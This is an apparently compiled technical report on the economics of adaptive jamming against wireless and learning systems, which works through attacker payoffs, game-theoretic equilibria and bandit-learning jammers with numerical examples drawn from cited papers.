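# Attacker cost and damage in adaptive jamming of learning systems

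## What jamming a learning system means, and how an attacker's payoff is counted

Jamming means deliberately blocking or drowning out the signals a system needs. In its most familiar form, a transmitter puts enough noise on a radio channel that the receiver can no longer make out the intended signal. States have long jammed each other's broadcasts. The Soviet Union jammed Western stations from 1948 until it largely stopped in 1987, and for much of that time both broadcasters and jammers kept raising their power. Two users who pick the same channel by accident can cause the same effect, but engineers usually call that interference.

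Jammers' targets now include systems that use machine learning. A mobile network may use it to decide which users get capacity, and a drone may fly on a controller trained in a simulator. Some jammers now observe their target and adjust their attack. Attacking this way uses energy, time and equipment, and risks discovery, so the most damaging attack may not be the most worthwhile. A defence can therefore succeed without stopping every attack, if it makes the damage too small to justify the attacker's costs. Judging whether it has done so requires measuring damage and cost on the same scale.

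### Kinds of jammer

In *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*, Xu, Trappe and colleagues (2005) define a jammer as an entity "purposefully trying to interfere with the physical transmission and reception of wireless communications". They built several jammers on small sensor radios and measured what share of the victim's packets (blocks of data) it managed to send, and what share of those arrived intact.

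A constant jammer transmits all the time. Xu and colleagues call it deceptive if its output looks like ordinary traffic. In their tests, the deceptive jammer was the most thorough, because it kept the victim's radio stuck in receiving mode and the victim sent nothing. A random jammer alternates between transmitting and sleeping, which saves energy but disrupts less. A reactive jammer stays quiet until it hears a transmission and then transmits over it. When the reactive jammer was close by, the victim still sent at least 99% of its packets, but none arrived. With the jammer about 15 inches farther away, at least 98% arrived. These transmitters were very weak, but the results show how much an attack's effect can depend on circumstances the jammer may not control.

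Researchers disagree about how much energy a reactive jammer saves. *A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015) rates it as more energy-efficient than constant or intermittent jamming and harder to detect, though less damaging, because the victim can still get onto the channel. Xu and colleagues doubt the energy saving, since the jammer's radio has to stay on to listen. Both can be right, depending on how much less power the device draws when listening than when transmitting, and on a small radio the gap may be narrow. Reactive jamming also leaves a trace. *Efficiency and detectability of random reactive jamming in carrier sense wireless networks* (2018) starts from the fact that Wi-Fi devices wait for silence before they transmit, a rule the jammer breaks when it transmits over them. *A measurement driven, 802.11 anti-jamming system* (2009), a study of defences for Wi-Fi, takes the random jammer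 as its main threat, arguing that sleep makes the device last longer and lowers the chance of detection, while reactive jammers can be hard to build.

An adaptive jammer changes when, where or how strongly it attacks according to what it observes. The simplest case is the reactive jammer, which observes only whether anyone is transmitting and has one fixed response. *A Communications Jamming Taxonomy*, by Lichtman, Poston and colleagues, uses "adaptive" only for jammers that follow a pre-programmed set of responses, and "learning" for those that change their behaviour based on earlier successes and failures. *Active RIS-Aided Anti-Jamming Wireless Communications* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies a defence that uses a panel to reflect and amplify radio waves. It applies "adaptive" to any jammer able to optimise its strategy. This wider sense covers both groups and is the useful one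 for economics, because it is the attacker's ability to respond to a change in the defence that matters there.

### What changes when the victim learns

A learning system develops or updates its behaviour by training on data or rewards. Many systems that jammers threaten use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. It learns only from these rewards, without being given the right answers.

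Jamming can hurt such a system by blocking its task: messages fail to arrive, regardless of how the network learned to send them. Jamming does this to any radio system, and the damage mostly ends when the jammer stops.

Jamming can also corrupt the training signal. *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (2021) studies a base station that uses RL to divide its radio capacity among "slices", virtual networks that run on the same equipment. When the jammer makes a transmission fail, the base station receives a low reward for what may have been a good decision, and it learns to avoid that decision. The policy then takes a while to recover after the jamming ends, whereas the effect of conventional jamming typically ends with the attack. Because the damage continues after the attacker's costs stop, a count that ends with the jamming understates the attacker's payoff. *Adversarial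 Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) also examines attacks on the training signal.

The remaining route is to withhold inputs from a trained policy. The controller still needs a position fix or a sensor reading at every step, and without one it must act on old information, perhaps in a situation its training never covered. *Harvest and Jam* (2025) analyses this mechanism in a system that need not involve learning. Its jammer attacks the links between sensors and a remote estimator, a program that works out the state of a distant process from the sensors' readings. The jammer aims to maximise the estimator's error.

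Damage is the victim's loss, measured in its own terms, such as throughput, failed requests, crashes or regret. Regret is how much less reward a learner earns than it would have by always making the best fixed choice. Suppose a radio picks between two channels a hundred times, and staying on the better one would have delivered 80 packets. If the radio delivered 65, its regret is 15. Regret suits attacks that mislead a learner, but it can miss the damage from attacks that leave no good choice. If the jammer blocks both channels completely, the radio delivers nothing, but the best fixed choice would also have delivered nothing, so regret is zero.

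When attacker and defender can both adjust, researchers usually model the contest with game theory and predict an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. Jia, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Game-theoretic Learning Anti-jamming Approaches in Wireless Networks*, point out that each side rarely has accurate information about the other, and propose trial-and-error learning as a way to cope. They also warn that a stable outcome is usually not the best one available. The contest may therefore settle at an equilibrium where the defender does badly.

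### What the attacker gives up

The attacker's most obvious cost is energy, which may be what limits a battery-powered jammer. Time on air is a separate cost, because a jammer busy with one target cannot attack another and because every transmission risks detection.

Lichtman and colleagues observe that a jammer needs some form of receiver to sense the victim's signal and time its attack to it, and that this takes a good deal of engineering. Learning adds heavy computation during training. The jammer also often cannot tell whether an attack worked, because the victim holds the information about what got through, and without a substitute for that information the jammer has to train on guesses. The attacker in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* uses as its substitute a count of the messages in which receivers report a failed packet.

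Equipment, however, can be ordinary. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021), a survey, describes research jammers that ran on off-the-shelf smartphones and on a commercial Wi-Fi card. The remaining factor, detection, is harder to quantify. Its consequences range from the victim changing channel, which wastes the jamming, to the loss of the device or the arrest of its owner.

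Stronger and longer attacks use more energy and air time. The attacker also pays for equipment and training before the first transmission, however weak the attack. These up-front costs affect the decision to attack but have little effect on how strong the attack should be.

### The payoff, and a worked example

The attacker's payoff is the value the attacker puts on the damage, minus the attack cost. Ba, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks*, give a typical version. A swarm of drones relies on a radio link, and another drone nearby may be a jammer or a harmless neighbour on the same frequencies. If it is a jammer, its payoff is

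ρ × (data rate lost) − β × (jamming power) − δ,

where the δ applies only if the swarm's defence goes off. Here ρ converts lost data into value for the attacker, β is the price of a unit of power, and δ is the penalty for triggering the defence. All three are modelling choices rather than measurements, and any conclusion about profit depends on them.

Under this formula, the jammer's measured gain rises when the swarm defends itself by boosting its transmitting power, even though the boost gets more data through. The formula measures lost data against what the link would carry at its current power with no jamming. A boost raises that benchmark by more than it raises the jammed rate, so any deterrence has to come from δ.

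Tang and colleagues define the payoff slightly differently, as the negative of the victim's signal quality (the ratio of the wanted signal to interference plus noise) minus a price times the jamming power. *Uncertainty-Aware Jamming Mitigation with Active RIS* (2026) does the same. A payoff of this form is negative even for a jammer that does nothing, so the break-even point is the payoff from staying silent, not zero.

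An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. An attacker transmits at power p. The damage, already in units of value to the attacker, is V·p/(p + k), where V is the most the attacker could ever destroy and k is the victim's resistance: the power at which half of V is gone. The cost is c·p. Damage climbs quickly at first and then flattens, because less and less remains to destroy, while every unit of power costs the same as the last. The attacker should add power for as long as the next unit destroys more than it costs. At power p, damage is rising at a rate of Vk/(p + k)² per unit, and setting that equal to c gives the best power:

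p = √(Vk/c) − k.

The very first bit of power destroys value at the rate V/k, so once c reaches V/k the best power is zero.

If V = 100, k = 1 and c = 4, the attacker's best power is 4, which does damage of 80 at a cost of 16, for a payoff of 64. Raising the power to 9 increases the damage by 10, to 90, but increases the cost by 20, to 36, so the payoff falls to 54.

Subtracting the payoff of silence from Tang and colleagues' formula gives exactly this curve, with V as the unjammed signal quality. Their jammer's best power also has the same square-root form, subject to a maximum. In their simulations, a jammer that always transmitted at that maximum had the worst payoff of all the cases they compared. That result depends on the penalty they chose for using power, and with a penalty close to zero, full power would have been the best choice.

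In the table, the defender raises the resistance k while V and c stay the same. The last column subtracts a fixed entry cost of 20, which applies only if the attacker attacks.

| Resistance k | Best power | Cost | Damage | Payoff | Payoff with entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 64 | 44 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 60 | 36 | 16 |
| 9 | 6 | 24 | 40 | 16 | −4 (stays out) |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 4 | −16 (stays out) |
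| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays out |

The attacker spends more at k = 9 than at k = 1 but gets less. Spending peaks at a resistance of about k = 6 and then declines, and at k = 25 the attacker stops attacking. An observer who saw only the rise in spending might conclude that the attacks were going well, even though the defence was working.

The entry cost does not change the best power for any attack, but it does change the point at which attacking stops. At k = 9, it turns a gain of 16 into a loss of 4, so the attacker stays out. The attacker breaks even at a resistance of about 7.6, where damage drops in one step from about 45 to zero. This assumes that the attacker pays the 20 for each attack. If the 20 buys a device that lasts for ten attacks, the entry cost is only 2 per attack, and attacking at k = 9 is profitable again.

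### A price or a budget

The payoffs so far all subtract an amount for each unit of power the attacker uses. Many papers instead set an attack budget, a fixed limit within which nothing is subtracted. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, the attacker can jam slices only up to a total amount of capacity, and its reward is the number of transmissions that fail. The jammer in *Harvest and Jam* is limited by the charge in its battery, which it refills from its surroundings, and by a maximum power on each link. The limit can also apply to the probability of detection, as in *Robust Game-theoretic Motion Planning over Extended Time Horizons* (2026), where a spacecraft jams a satellite that is trying to receive a command from the ground. Tang and colleagues use both a per-unit deduction and a fixed limit.

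The choice affects what a result can show. If the attacker in the worked example has a budget of 9 units of power and no price, it will use all 9 whatever the defender does, because more power adds damage and takes nothing from its payoff. Damage falls from 90 at k = 1 to 50 at k = 9 and about 26 at k = 25, but no finite resistance brings it to zero. A model with only a budget can show how much harm an attacker of given means can do, but not that a defence has made attacking unprofitable, because nothing in the model counts as a loss to the attacker.

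A budget and a price can still lead to the same attack. At k = 1, a price of 1 per unit also makes 9 the best power, so it is indistinguishable from a budget of 9 until conditions change. A battery is somewhere between a budget and a price. Energy the jammer uses now is unavailable later, so each unit has an implicit price equal to the damage it could have done at a better moment.

### Moving along a curve and shifting it

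The cost–damage curve gives the greatest damage an attacker can do at each level of cost, against a given defence. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, compute such curves for attacks made of separate steps. In one of their examples, a factory, a cyberattack costs 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Forcing a door as well brings the cost to 3 and the damage to $210,000. Breaking in and destroying the production robot costs 5 and does $310,000. Forcing the door alone costs 2 and does $10,000 of damage, so it is off the curve because it costs more than the cyberattack and does less damage.

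The factory also shows that a price per unit and a budget can lead to different choices. An attacker with a budget of 3 would choose the $210,000 attack, but one who pays for each unit never would. This is because the extra $10,000 is worth having only if a unit costs less than $5,000, and at that price the $310,000 attack is even better.

Along any one curve, more damage costs more, because the curve leaves out every attack whose damage a cheaper one can match. But an attacker who spends more than another doesn't necessarily do more damage, because the two can be on different curves. Suppose that in the worked example an unskilled attacker faces a resistance of 9, while a skilled one, who knows where the victim is weak, faces a resistance of 1. At a cost of 24, the unskilled attacker does damage of 40 and the skilled one about 86. Left to choose, the skilled attacker would spend only 16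 and still do damage of 80, which is twice the damage the unskilled attacker does at a cost of 24.

Lichtman and colleagues describe this kind of shift. A jammer that knows nothing about the target's signal can do no better than spread noise across the whole band. One that knows the target's protocol, the rules by which its devices communicate, can probably do its damage with less power and less risk of detection. The attacker must invest in sensing and training to gain this knowledge. In the example, the better curve raises the payoff from 16 to 64, so the knowledge is worth up to 48 per attack, and an attacker who expects to strike often could justify a large investment.

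### How much blocking makes an attack unprofitable

Detection gives the simplest break-even rule. If an attack brings a benefit b when it gets through and costs c either way, and the defence blocks it with probability d, the expected payoff is b(1 − d) − c. This is positive only if d is below 1 − c/b. An attack with a benefit of 80 and a cost of 16 is worthwhile until the defence blocks 80% of attempts. With a benefit of 40 and a cost of 24, as in the worked example at k = 9, blocking 40% is enough to remove the expected gain.

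*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models cyberattacks in general using this rule. Each agent chooses whether to attack and whether to defend itself, and tends to copy agents who are doing better. In a population of 100 where anyone can meet anyone, attackers and defenders coexisted over a wide range of attack costs and blocking probabilities. On a 100 by 100 grid, where agents deal only with their four neighbours, agents who defended and did not attack took over a much larger part of that range, and the boundaries between outcomes were sharp. In one set of grid runs, the benefit was 0.7 and the cost 0.4, so the threshold was about 0.43. Attackers held on for a long time when the defence blocked 20% of attacks, and defenders took over quickly when it blocked 60%.

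Those runs fit the rule, but other parts of the paper support it less well. Bashir and colleagues use four settings to compare conditions favourable to attack and to defence, and in two of them the attack cost equals or exceeds the benefit. Attackers would have no net gain there even if nobody defended, so their decline in those settings is not evidence about blocking. The rule also covers only attacks on defended targets. Attacking an undefended target still yields b − c, so a population with enough undefended targets can sustain attackers however good the defence is elsewhere.

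For jamming, the rule also has the problem of treating the attack as fixed, when an adaptive jammer can reduce its power. At k = 1 in the worked example, blocking 80% of attempts reduces the payoff of the power-4 attack to zero, but an attack at a power of about 1.2 still has a payoff of about 6. Every attack becomes unprofitable only when the blocking rate d reaches 1 − ck/V, which is 96%. At k = 9, the required rate is 64%, compared with 40% under the simple rule. A defender who set the blocking rate from the measured benefit and cost of current attacks would stop those attacks, but weaker ones would replace them.

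Even these higher figures assume that a weak attack is as easy to block as a strong one, which may not hold in the drone model of Ba and colleagues. If the jammer can choose a power at which the link degrades exactly as it would with a harmless neighbour, the swarm learns nothing from the reading and has only its prior estimate of how likely a jammer is. It should then respond only if that estimate is above a threshold, which depends on the losses from false alarms and missed attacks. If responding to a harmless neighbour lowers the swarm's payoff by 2 and responding to a real jammer raises it by 6, the threshold is 25%. Below that, the swarm does best not to respond, so the jammer's payoff is reduced by the power it uses but not by the penalty.

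## A jammer that pays for transmission: power and timing games

In the worked example, the defence stays fixed while the attacker looks for the best power. A real transmitter can respond, and its own power also has a cost. *A Jamming Game in Wireless Networks with Transmission Cost* (Altman, Avrachenkov and Garnaev, 2007) therefore includes a transmission cost for both sides.

### Both sides pay for power

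A transmitter and a jammer each spread their power over several channels. Let T_i and J_i be their powers on channel i, n_i the background noise there, and c_V and c_J the prices that victim and jammer pay per unit of power. Ignoring differences in how well each signal carries, the payoffs are

victim: Σ ln(1 + T_i/(n_i + J_i)) − c_V Σ T_i

jammer: −Σ ln(1 + T_i/(n_i + J_i)) − c_J Σ J_i.

The logarithm is the data rate on a channel. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss. This game is not zero-sum, because adding the two payoffs cancels the data rates but leaves both sides' penalties for using power. If both sides cut their power in a way that keeps the data rates the same, both gain.

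The equilibrium is a form of water-filling. Without a jammer, a transmitter can treat the noise as the uneven floor of a tank and pour in power until the surface is level. Quiet channels get the most power, and channels whose floor is above the surface get none. With a jammer there are two levels. The victim adds power to a channel until T_i + J_i + n_i = 1/c_V, and the jammer adds power until J_i + n_i = 1/(c_V + c_J), which is lower. The jammer therefore raises the floor of the quietest channels to a common height, and the victim adds its own power above that.

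If c_V is 0.1 and c_J is 0.4, the victim's level is 10 and the jammer's is 2. On a channel with noise of 1, the jammer adds 1 and the victim adds 8. On a channel with noise of 5, the victim adds 5 and the jammer adds nothing, because the noise is already above its level. Neither side uses a channel with noise of 12.

A higher price for the jammer lowers its level, so it stops jamming the noisier channels first. It stops jamming the last one when c_J reaches the break-even point 1/n − c_V, where n is the lowest noise on any channel. In the example, this point is 0.9. Until then, the data rate on a jammed channel is ln(1 + c_J/c_V), which depends only on the ratio of the two prices. Halving the victim's price for power therefore has the same effect on that channel's data rate as doubling the jammer's price.

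### Hiding data in silence

The power that the jammer and the victim use against each other is wasted, so the victim may be able to find an outcome that both sides prefer. *Defeating jamming with the power of silence* (D'Oro, Galluccio and colleagues, 2014) describes one, for a reactive jammer that runs on a battery. The jammer can ruin the contents of every packet, but it needs a moment to notice a transmission, so the receiver can still tell when each packet began. The victim encodes data in the length of the silence between the end of the jamming signal and the start of its next packet. The jammer can't erase this data and can only slow it down by transmitting for longer, which delays the next silence.

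The victim chooses x, the longest silence it will use, and the actual silences vary at random between zero and x. The jammer chooses y, the average length of its signal. If the clocks are accurate to Δ and the jammer takes a time T_AJ to react, each silence carries about log₂(x/Δ) bits, and a full cycle lasts T_AJ + y + x/2 on average. The victim's data rate is therefore

C = log₂(x/Δ) / (T_AJ + y + x/2).

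The two utilities, as D'Oro and colleagues call the payoffs, are

victim: C − c_T*·T_P·P_T

jammer: −C − c_T·y·P.

The victim's energy term covers the power P_T it uses to send a packet of length T_P, weighted by c_T*. Neither side's choice changes this term, so it doesn't affect the game. The jammer, whose power is P, has its own weight c_T, which is the reduction in the victim's data rate, in bits per second, that the jammer would give up to save one joule. The higher c_T is, the more the jammer favors saving energy over doing damage.

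For a given x, the jammer's best signal length is

y = √(log₂(x/Δ)/(c_T·P)) − T_AJ − x/2,

or zero if that is negative. It is the same square-root form as in the worked example, with time in place of power.

D'Oro and colleagues prove that simultaneous play, in which each side chooses the best reply to the other, has exactly one equilibrium. They compare it with a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game, in which the victim commits to a choice and the jammer observes it before responding. The values in the table come from their formulas and settings (a reaction time of 15 µs, clocks accurate to 1 µs and a power of 2 W), with c_T at 10⁸, which is within the range they consider realistic. The last three columns are in thousands of bits per second.

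| | Longest silence (µs) | Average jamming (µs) | Victim's rate | Jammer's energy charge | Jammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jammer | 16.6 | – | 174 | – | – |
| Victim ignores the jammer | 16.6 | 119 | 28.5 | 23.8 | −52.3 |
| Both choose at once | 81 | 123 | 35.6 | 24.5 | −60.1 |
| Victim commits first | 384 | 0 | 41.4 | 0 | −41.4 |

Commitment stops the jamming because the victim can raise its rate by making its silences longer than in simultaneous play. Longer silences lengthen the cycle, so each extra microsecond of jamming does less damage, and the jammer shortens its signal. The bits carried by each silence grow in proportion to log₂(x/Δ), but the cycle grows only with the square root of log₂(x/Δ), because the shorter jamming offsets part of the longer silence. The victim's rate therefore rises until the jamming reaches zero at 384 µs. Past that point there is no jamming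 left to reduce, so longer silences only waste time.

The victim gains 5,800 bits per second over simultaneous play. The jammer loses the same amount in damage but saves energy that it values at 24,500, so it gains too. This outcome depends on commitment, which prevents the victim from returning to silences of 16.6 µs when the jammer is silent. In simultaneous play, the victim would want to return to them, which would make jamming worthwhile again.

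This requires that the jammer can observe x and that the victim knows c_T, can keep to its choice, and can tolerate the delay, which its utility does not count separately from the data rate. The jammer's price must also be above zero and below a threshold of about 3.7 × 10⁹ with these settings. Above the threshold, the jammer does not jam the silences even in simultaneous play, so commitment adds nothing.

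Even with zero jamming, the victim's rate is 76% below what it would be with no jammer, because the victim slows itself down to keep the jammer quiet. Most of the damage comes from the threat of jamming, which the jammer doesn't have to carry out while the victim gives way. D'Oro and colleagues note that "zero" refers only to the attack on the silences, and that the jammer still transmits briefly to ruin each packet.

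The victim will rarely know c_T exactly. D'Oro and colleagues find that a victim that knows only that c_T lies between 10⁵ and 10⁹ does nearly as well as possible by assuming the highest value, keeping more than 75% of the rate it would have with full knowledge. In their model, a victim that assumes the lowest value, so as to deter even the most determined attacker, can lose far more than one that tolerates some jamming. If the true value is 10⁸, a victim that assumes 10⁹ uses silences too short to prevent all jamming, but still gets about 86% of the best rate. One that assumes 10⁵ stops the jamming with silences of up to 17 milliseconds, but gets only about 4%.

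### Power that adds no damage

A jammer can also reach a point where more power gains it nothing, even if using power carries no penalty. *On the Capacity of Rate-Adaptive Packetized Wireless Communication Links under Jamming* (Firouzbakht, Noubir and Salehi, 2012) studies a transmitter that chooses a data rate for each packet without knowing how strongly it will be jammed. A slower rate survives more jamming, but the packet is lost if the jamming exceeds the level the transmitter allowed for. The jammer has a peak power for any one packet, J_Max, and a limit on its average power. The game is zero-sum, and it limits the jammer's power without penalizing its use.

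The jammer does best by varying its power unpredictably. If its average power is above a threshold, J_TH, the transmitter's best reply is to send every packet at the slowest rate, as though the jammer were always at its peak. When both sides can choose from a continuous range, the threshold is

J_TH = J_Max − R(J_Max) ∫ dJ/R(J),

where R(J) is the fastest rate that survives jamming of power J, and the integral runs from zero to J_Max.

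With a signal power of 15, noise of 1 and a peak jamming power of 4, the link runs at a rate of 2 without jamming and 1 under constant jamming at the peak. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.93. A jammer with an average power of 0.93 therefore does as much damage as one that transmits at 4 all the time, with less than a quarter of the power. A steady jammer with a power of 1 would only reduce the rate to about 1.5.

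The cost–damage curve for this link rises steeply and then goes flat. An average power of about 0.33 brings the rate down to 1.3. Another 0.6 brings it down to 1, and any power beyond that has no further effect. If power has any positive price, a jammer would therefore use at most 0.93. Estimating damage from average power alone would underestimate a weak jammer that randomises below the threshold and overestimate the benefit of a larger budget above it.

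### Reflecting surfaces

The recent models of a victim with a reflecting surface keep the leader–follower structure but return to a price on power. In the model of Tang and colleagues, the victim first sets its transmitting power, its antennas and the surface, and the jammer then chooses its power P. Let S be the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver, Z the noise there, and G the fraction of the jammer's power that gets through. In these symbols, the jammer's payoff is

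−S/(G·P + Z) − c_J·P.

As in the worked example, this is concave in P (each extra unit of power adds less damage than the last), so there is a single best power,

P = √(S/(c_J·G)) − Z/G,

with a floor of zero and a ceiling at the jammer's maximum.

The surface amplifies the wanted signal, which raises S, and can weaken the path from the jammer, which lowers G. If the jammer's best power is between its minimum and maximum, the resulting signal quality is √(c_J·S/G). Doubling S then improves signal quality by only 41%, whereas it would roughly double signal quality against strong jamming at fixed power.

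The jammer stays silent only if S·G is no more than c_J·Z². A stronger signal makes this condition harder to meet because it gives the jammer more to destroy. To keep the jammer silent, the surface has to reduce G, and the background noise in the simulations is so low that the surface would have to block the jammer almost completely. Tang and colleagues find that the jammer often uses about the same power with the surface as without it, or slightly less. The surface protects the victim mainly by making the jamming less effective. The jammer's payoff falls as the surface gets more reflecting elements, and falls much faster if the elements amplify the signal than if they only reflect it.

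The two papers report opposite effects of the price of power on the jammer's payoff. Tang and colleagues report that the payoff improves as power gets more expensive, because the jammer uses less. This does not follow from their formula, because with the defence fixed, every attack costs at least as much as before, so the best available payoff cannot rise. In their simulations, the victim also responds to the higher price by transmitting more strongly, which hurts the jammer further. *Uncertainty-Aware Jamming Mitigation with Active RIS*, by largely the same researchers, finds that the jammer's payoff falls as the price rises, as the formula implies.

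The later paper also assumes that the jammer knows the radio channels exactly, while the victim has only estimates of those that carry the jamming. It compares a defence that allows for errors in these estimates with one that treats them as exact. The second defence leaves both the victim and the jammer worse off. According to the researchers, a badly matched defence provokes a high-power attack, and using that much power greatly reduces the jammer's payoff. Both sides can be worse off because the game is not zero-sum, so a defender who judged the two designs by the attacker's payoff alone would choose the wrong one.

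### When a higher cost does not make attacks rarer

In the games with a price discussed so far, the jammer chooses how much to jam, and it jams less when the price is higher. That may not hold if it can choose only whether to attack. If the defender always runs an expensive defence, the jammer doesn't attack and the defence is wasted, but if the defender never runs it, the jammer always attacks. The only equilibrium may then be a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random with fixed probabilities. A side will randomise only if its options are equally good, and that depends on how often the other side acts. Each side's frequency therefore depends on the other side's payoffs.

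Badia and Gringoli, in *A Game of One/Two Strategic Friendly Jammers versus a Malicious Strategic Node*, work out an example in which the jammer is the defender. A network jams unauthorised transmissions, such as those of a student cheating in an exam, and the attacker is the unauthorised transmitter. An attack that gets through earns the attacker r and costs the network r. Stopping one is worth 1 to the network. Jamming fails with probability f, and the network pays for it whether or not an attack comes. The paper gives both sides the same transmission cost. Separating it into c_A for the attacker and c_J for the jammer shows which cost does what:

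attack frequency = c_J / ((1 + r)(1 − f))

jamming frequency = (1 − c_A/r) / (1 − f).

The attack frequency does not depend on the attacker's own cost. With r = 1, f = 0.1 and both costs at 0.2, the attacker transmits 11% of the time and the network jams 89% of the time. Doubling the attacker's cost to 0.4 leaves the attack frequency at 11%, but the network then jams only 67% of the time, and the share of attacks that get through doubles from 20% to 40%. The network's average loss is unchanged, because its savings on jamming offset the added losses from successful attacks. Lowering the network's jamming cost would reduce the attack frequency in proportion.

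The same reasoning applies if the jammer is hostile and its victim decides whether to switch on a resource-intensive defence. The number of attacks could then stay the same even if every attack took more resources, and it might fall only because the defence took fewer resources to run.

Adding defenders can increase the number of attacks. When Badia and Gringoli add a second jammer that does not coordinate with the first, each has an incentive to save power and let the other jam. With the original numbers, the attack frequency rises from 11% to 25%. Each jammer still does better than a single one, making a small average gain instead of a loss, because it benefits from a stopped attack even if the other did the jamming.

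The formulas behind this objection hold only while the attacker's cost is between f·r and r. Above r, even an attack that always gets through costs more than it gains, so the attacker does not attack. Raising the attacker's cost may therefore leave the attack frequency unchanged over a wide range, then cut it to zero once the cost passes r. The objection also depends on all-or-nothing choices. In the game of Altman and colleagues, where both sides can adjust their power smoothly, neither needs to randomise, and raising the jammer's transmission cost does reduce jamming.

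The result also depends on both sides moving simultaneously. If the network could commit to jamming slightly more often than it does in equilibrium, attacks would have a negative expected payoff and the attacker would stay out. At an attacker's cost of 0.2, the network would lose about 0.18 per round to jamming, more than the 0.11 it loses in equilibrium. At a cost of 0.6, it would need to jam only a little over 44% of the time and would lose about 0.09 per round, less than in equilibrium. A higher attack cost can therefore help the network even where it has no direct effect on how often attacks happen, because the network loses less by credibly committing to defend.

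## A jammer that has to learn how to attack

In the power and timing games, the jammer knows how much damage each choice will do. A real jammer usually doesn't, because the damage depends on the victim's settings and on radio conditions at the victim's receiver. It can find out by trying different attacks and watching the results, but failed attempts also use energy and time.

*Jamming Bandits* (Amuru, Tekin and colleagues, 2014) treats learning how to jam as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it, so testing a new machine uses up a play that could have gone to the best one found so far. For the jammer, each "machine" is a combination of signal type, average power and share of time spent transmitting. The jammer estimates the damage by counting the receiver's reports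 of packets that arrived or failed.

### Rewarding damage per unit of power

The jammer's reward for each attempt is

max(error rate − target, 0) / average power.

An attack succeeds if it pushes the error rate above the target, which is 80% of packets in one set of simulations. Among attacks that do equal damage, the one that uses the least power gets the highest reward.

Unlike a reward that subtracts a cost, this one is never negative, and an attack that misses the target scores zero however much power it used. If the target is damage of 50 in the worked example from the start of the report, the reward is highest at a power of about 2.4 times the victim's resistance k. At k = 1, that power gives the attacker a payoff of 61, close to the best possible 64. At k = 9, the reward is highest at a power of about 22, which does damage of 71 at a cost of 87. The attacker loses 16, whereas a power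 of 6 would have gained 16.

A jammer with this reward therefore uses more power against a stronger defence, up to the limit of its equipment, and has no break-even point. Amuru and colleagues also give it a minimum power above zero, so it can't learn to stay silent.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Here the regret is the jammer's own, measured against the best fixed combination. It is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of attempts, n, so that the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. Amuru and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than

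N · n^(3/4) · (log n)^(1/4),

where N is the number of signal types. This form applies when a small change in power or air time changes the reward by at most a proportionate amount. Earlier work on bandits usually assumed this kind of smoothness, but Amuru and colleagues derive it from the formulas for radio errors.

The exponent comes from balancing two losses. Power and air time can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm tests a grid of M values for each, or M² combinations for each signal type. A coarse grid may miss the best combination, which causes a loss at most proportional to n/M, while a fine grid has more combinations to test, which causes a loss at most proportional to M·√(n log n). The two losses balance when M is proportional to (n/log n)^(1/4), and substituting this value into either one gives the bound.

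The theorem guarantees that the jammer's average reward approaches that of the best fixed combination, but that combination may not be worth using. Even if the reward did subtract costs, a jammer that couldn't stay silent would settle on the attack that lost the least.

### The cost of exploration

The theorem gives the bound only up to a constant factor, so calculating a figure requires assuming a constant. Assuming a constant of 1, rewards between 0 and 1, and one signal type, the bound is about 1,740 for 10,000 attempts (0.17 per attempt) and about 61,000 for a million attempts (0.06 per attempt). Whatever the constant, this hundredfold increase in attempts raises the bound only about 35-fold, so having to learn is a greater handicap per attempt in a short attack.

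Another of their theorems does state its constants. It implies that the jammer should expect to try a poor combination at most about

8 · ln n / Δ² + 4.3

times, where Δ is the gap between its average reward and the best one. Over 10,000 attempts, this allows about 300 tries of a combination with a gap of 0.5, and about 7,400 tries of one with a gap of 0.1. A nearly good attack is hard to tell from the best one, although each mistaken use of it also costs less. With dozens of poor combinations, these limits can add up to more than 10,000 and so rule nothing out.

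In simulations, the algorithm did much better than the bounds, but it still took more than 50,000 attempts to settle, at one packet per attempt. A version that discards poor combinations early took about 10,000.

Regret measures lost reward, so it doesn't directly measure the attacker's cost. Suppose each trial in the worked example costs 16 and does 10 damage on average, for a loss of 6. After 50,000 trials, the attacker has lost 300,000. At k = 1, where a well-chosen attack has a payoff of 64, recovering this takes about 4,700 attacks. At k = 9, where the payoff is 16, it takes 18,750. A defence can therefore make learning unprofitable for an attacker who expects to attack only a few thousand times, even if each attack would be profitable once the attacker had learned.

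Small errors that remain after learning can also force a jammer to attack many more packets. Amuru and colleagues give the example of a jammer that wants to destroy 100 packets, where a packet is lost if more than 10% of its symbols are wrong. If the best attack corrupts 7.5% of symbols on average and the learned attack corrupts 6.5%, the jammer may have to attack 865 packets instead of 463.

### Learning from similar attacks

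The original algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every combination, even though similar attacks tend to have similar results. *Linear Jamming Bandits* (Thornton and Buehrer, 2022) instead predicts each combination's reward from three features of its record: its average reward, how often it has succeeded, and its best result. The algorithm learns one set of weights for all combinations, so each trial also improves its predictions for the other combinations.

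This made learning roughly ten times faster. In a simulation with 3,000 combinations, the older algorithm was still exploring after 10,000 packets. In another, the jammer also chose its power. By the paper's description of the grid, that makes 30,000 combinations, too many for the older algorithm to try each one in 10,000 packets. The linear version learned, but it didn't get close to the best attack in that time.

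The linear version loses the guarantee that the jammer will eventually find the best attack. A very coarse grid also speeds up learning, but in the simulations it left both algorithms with a much worse attack. Thornton and Buehrer suggest studying a jammer that can get extra feedback at an explicit cost.

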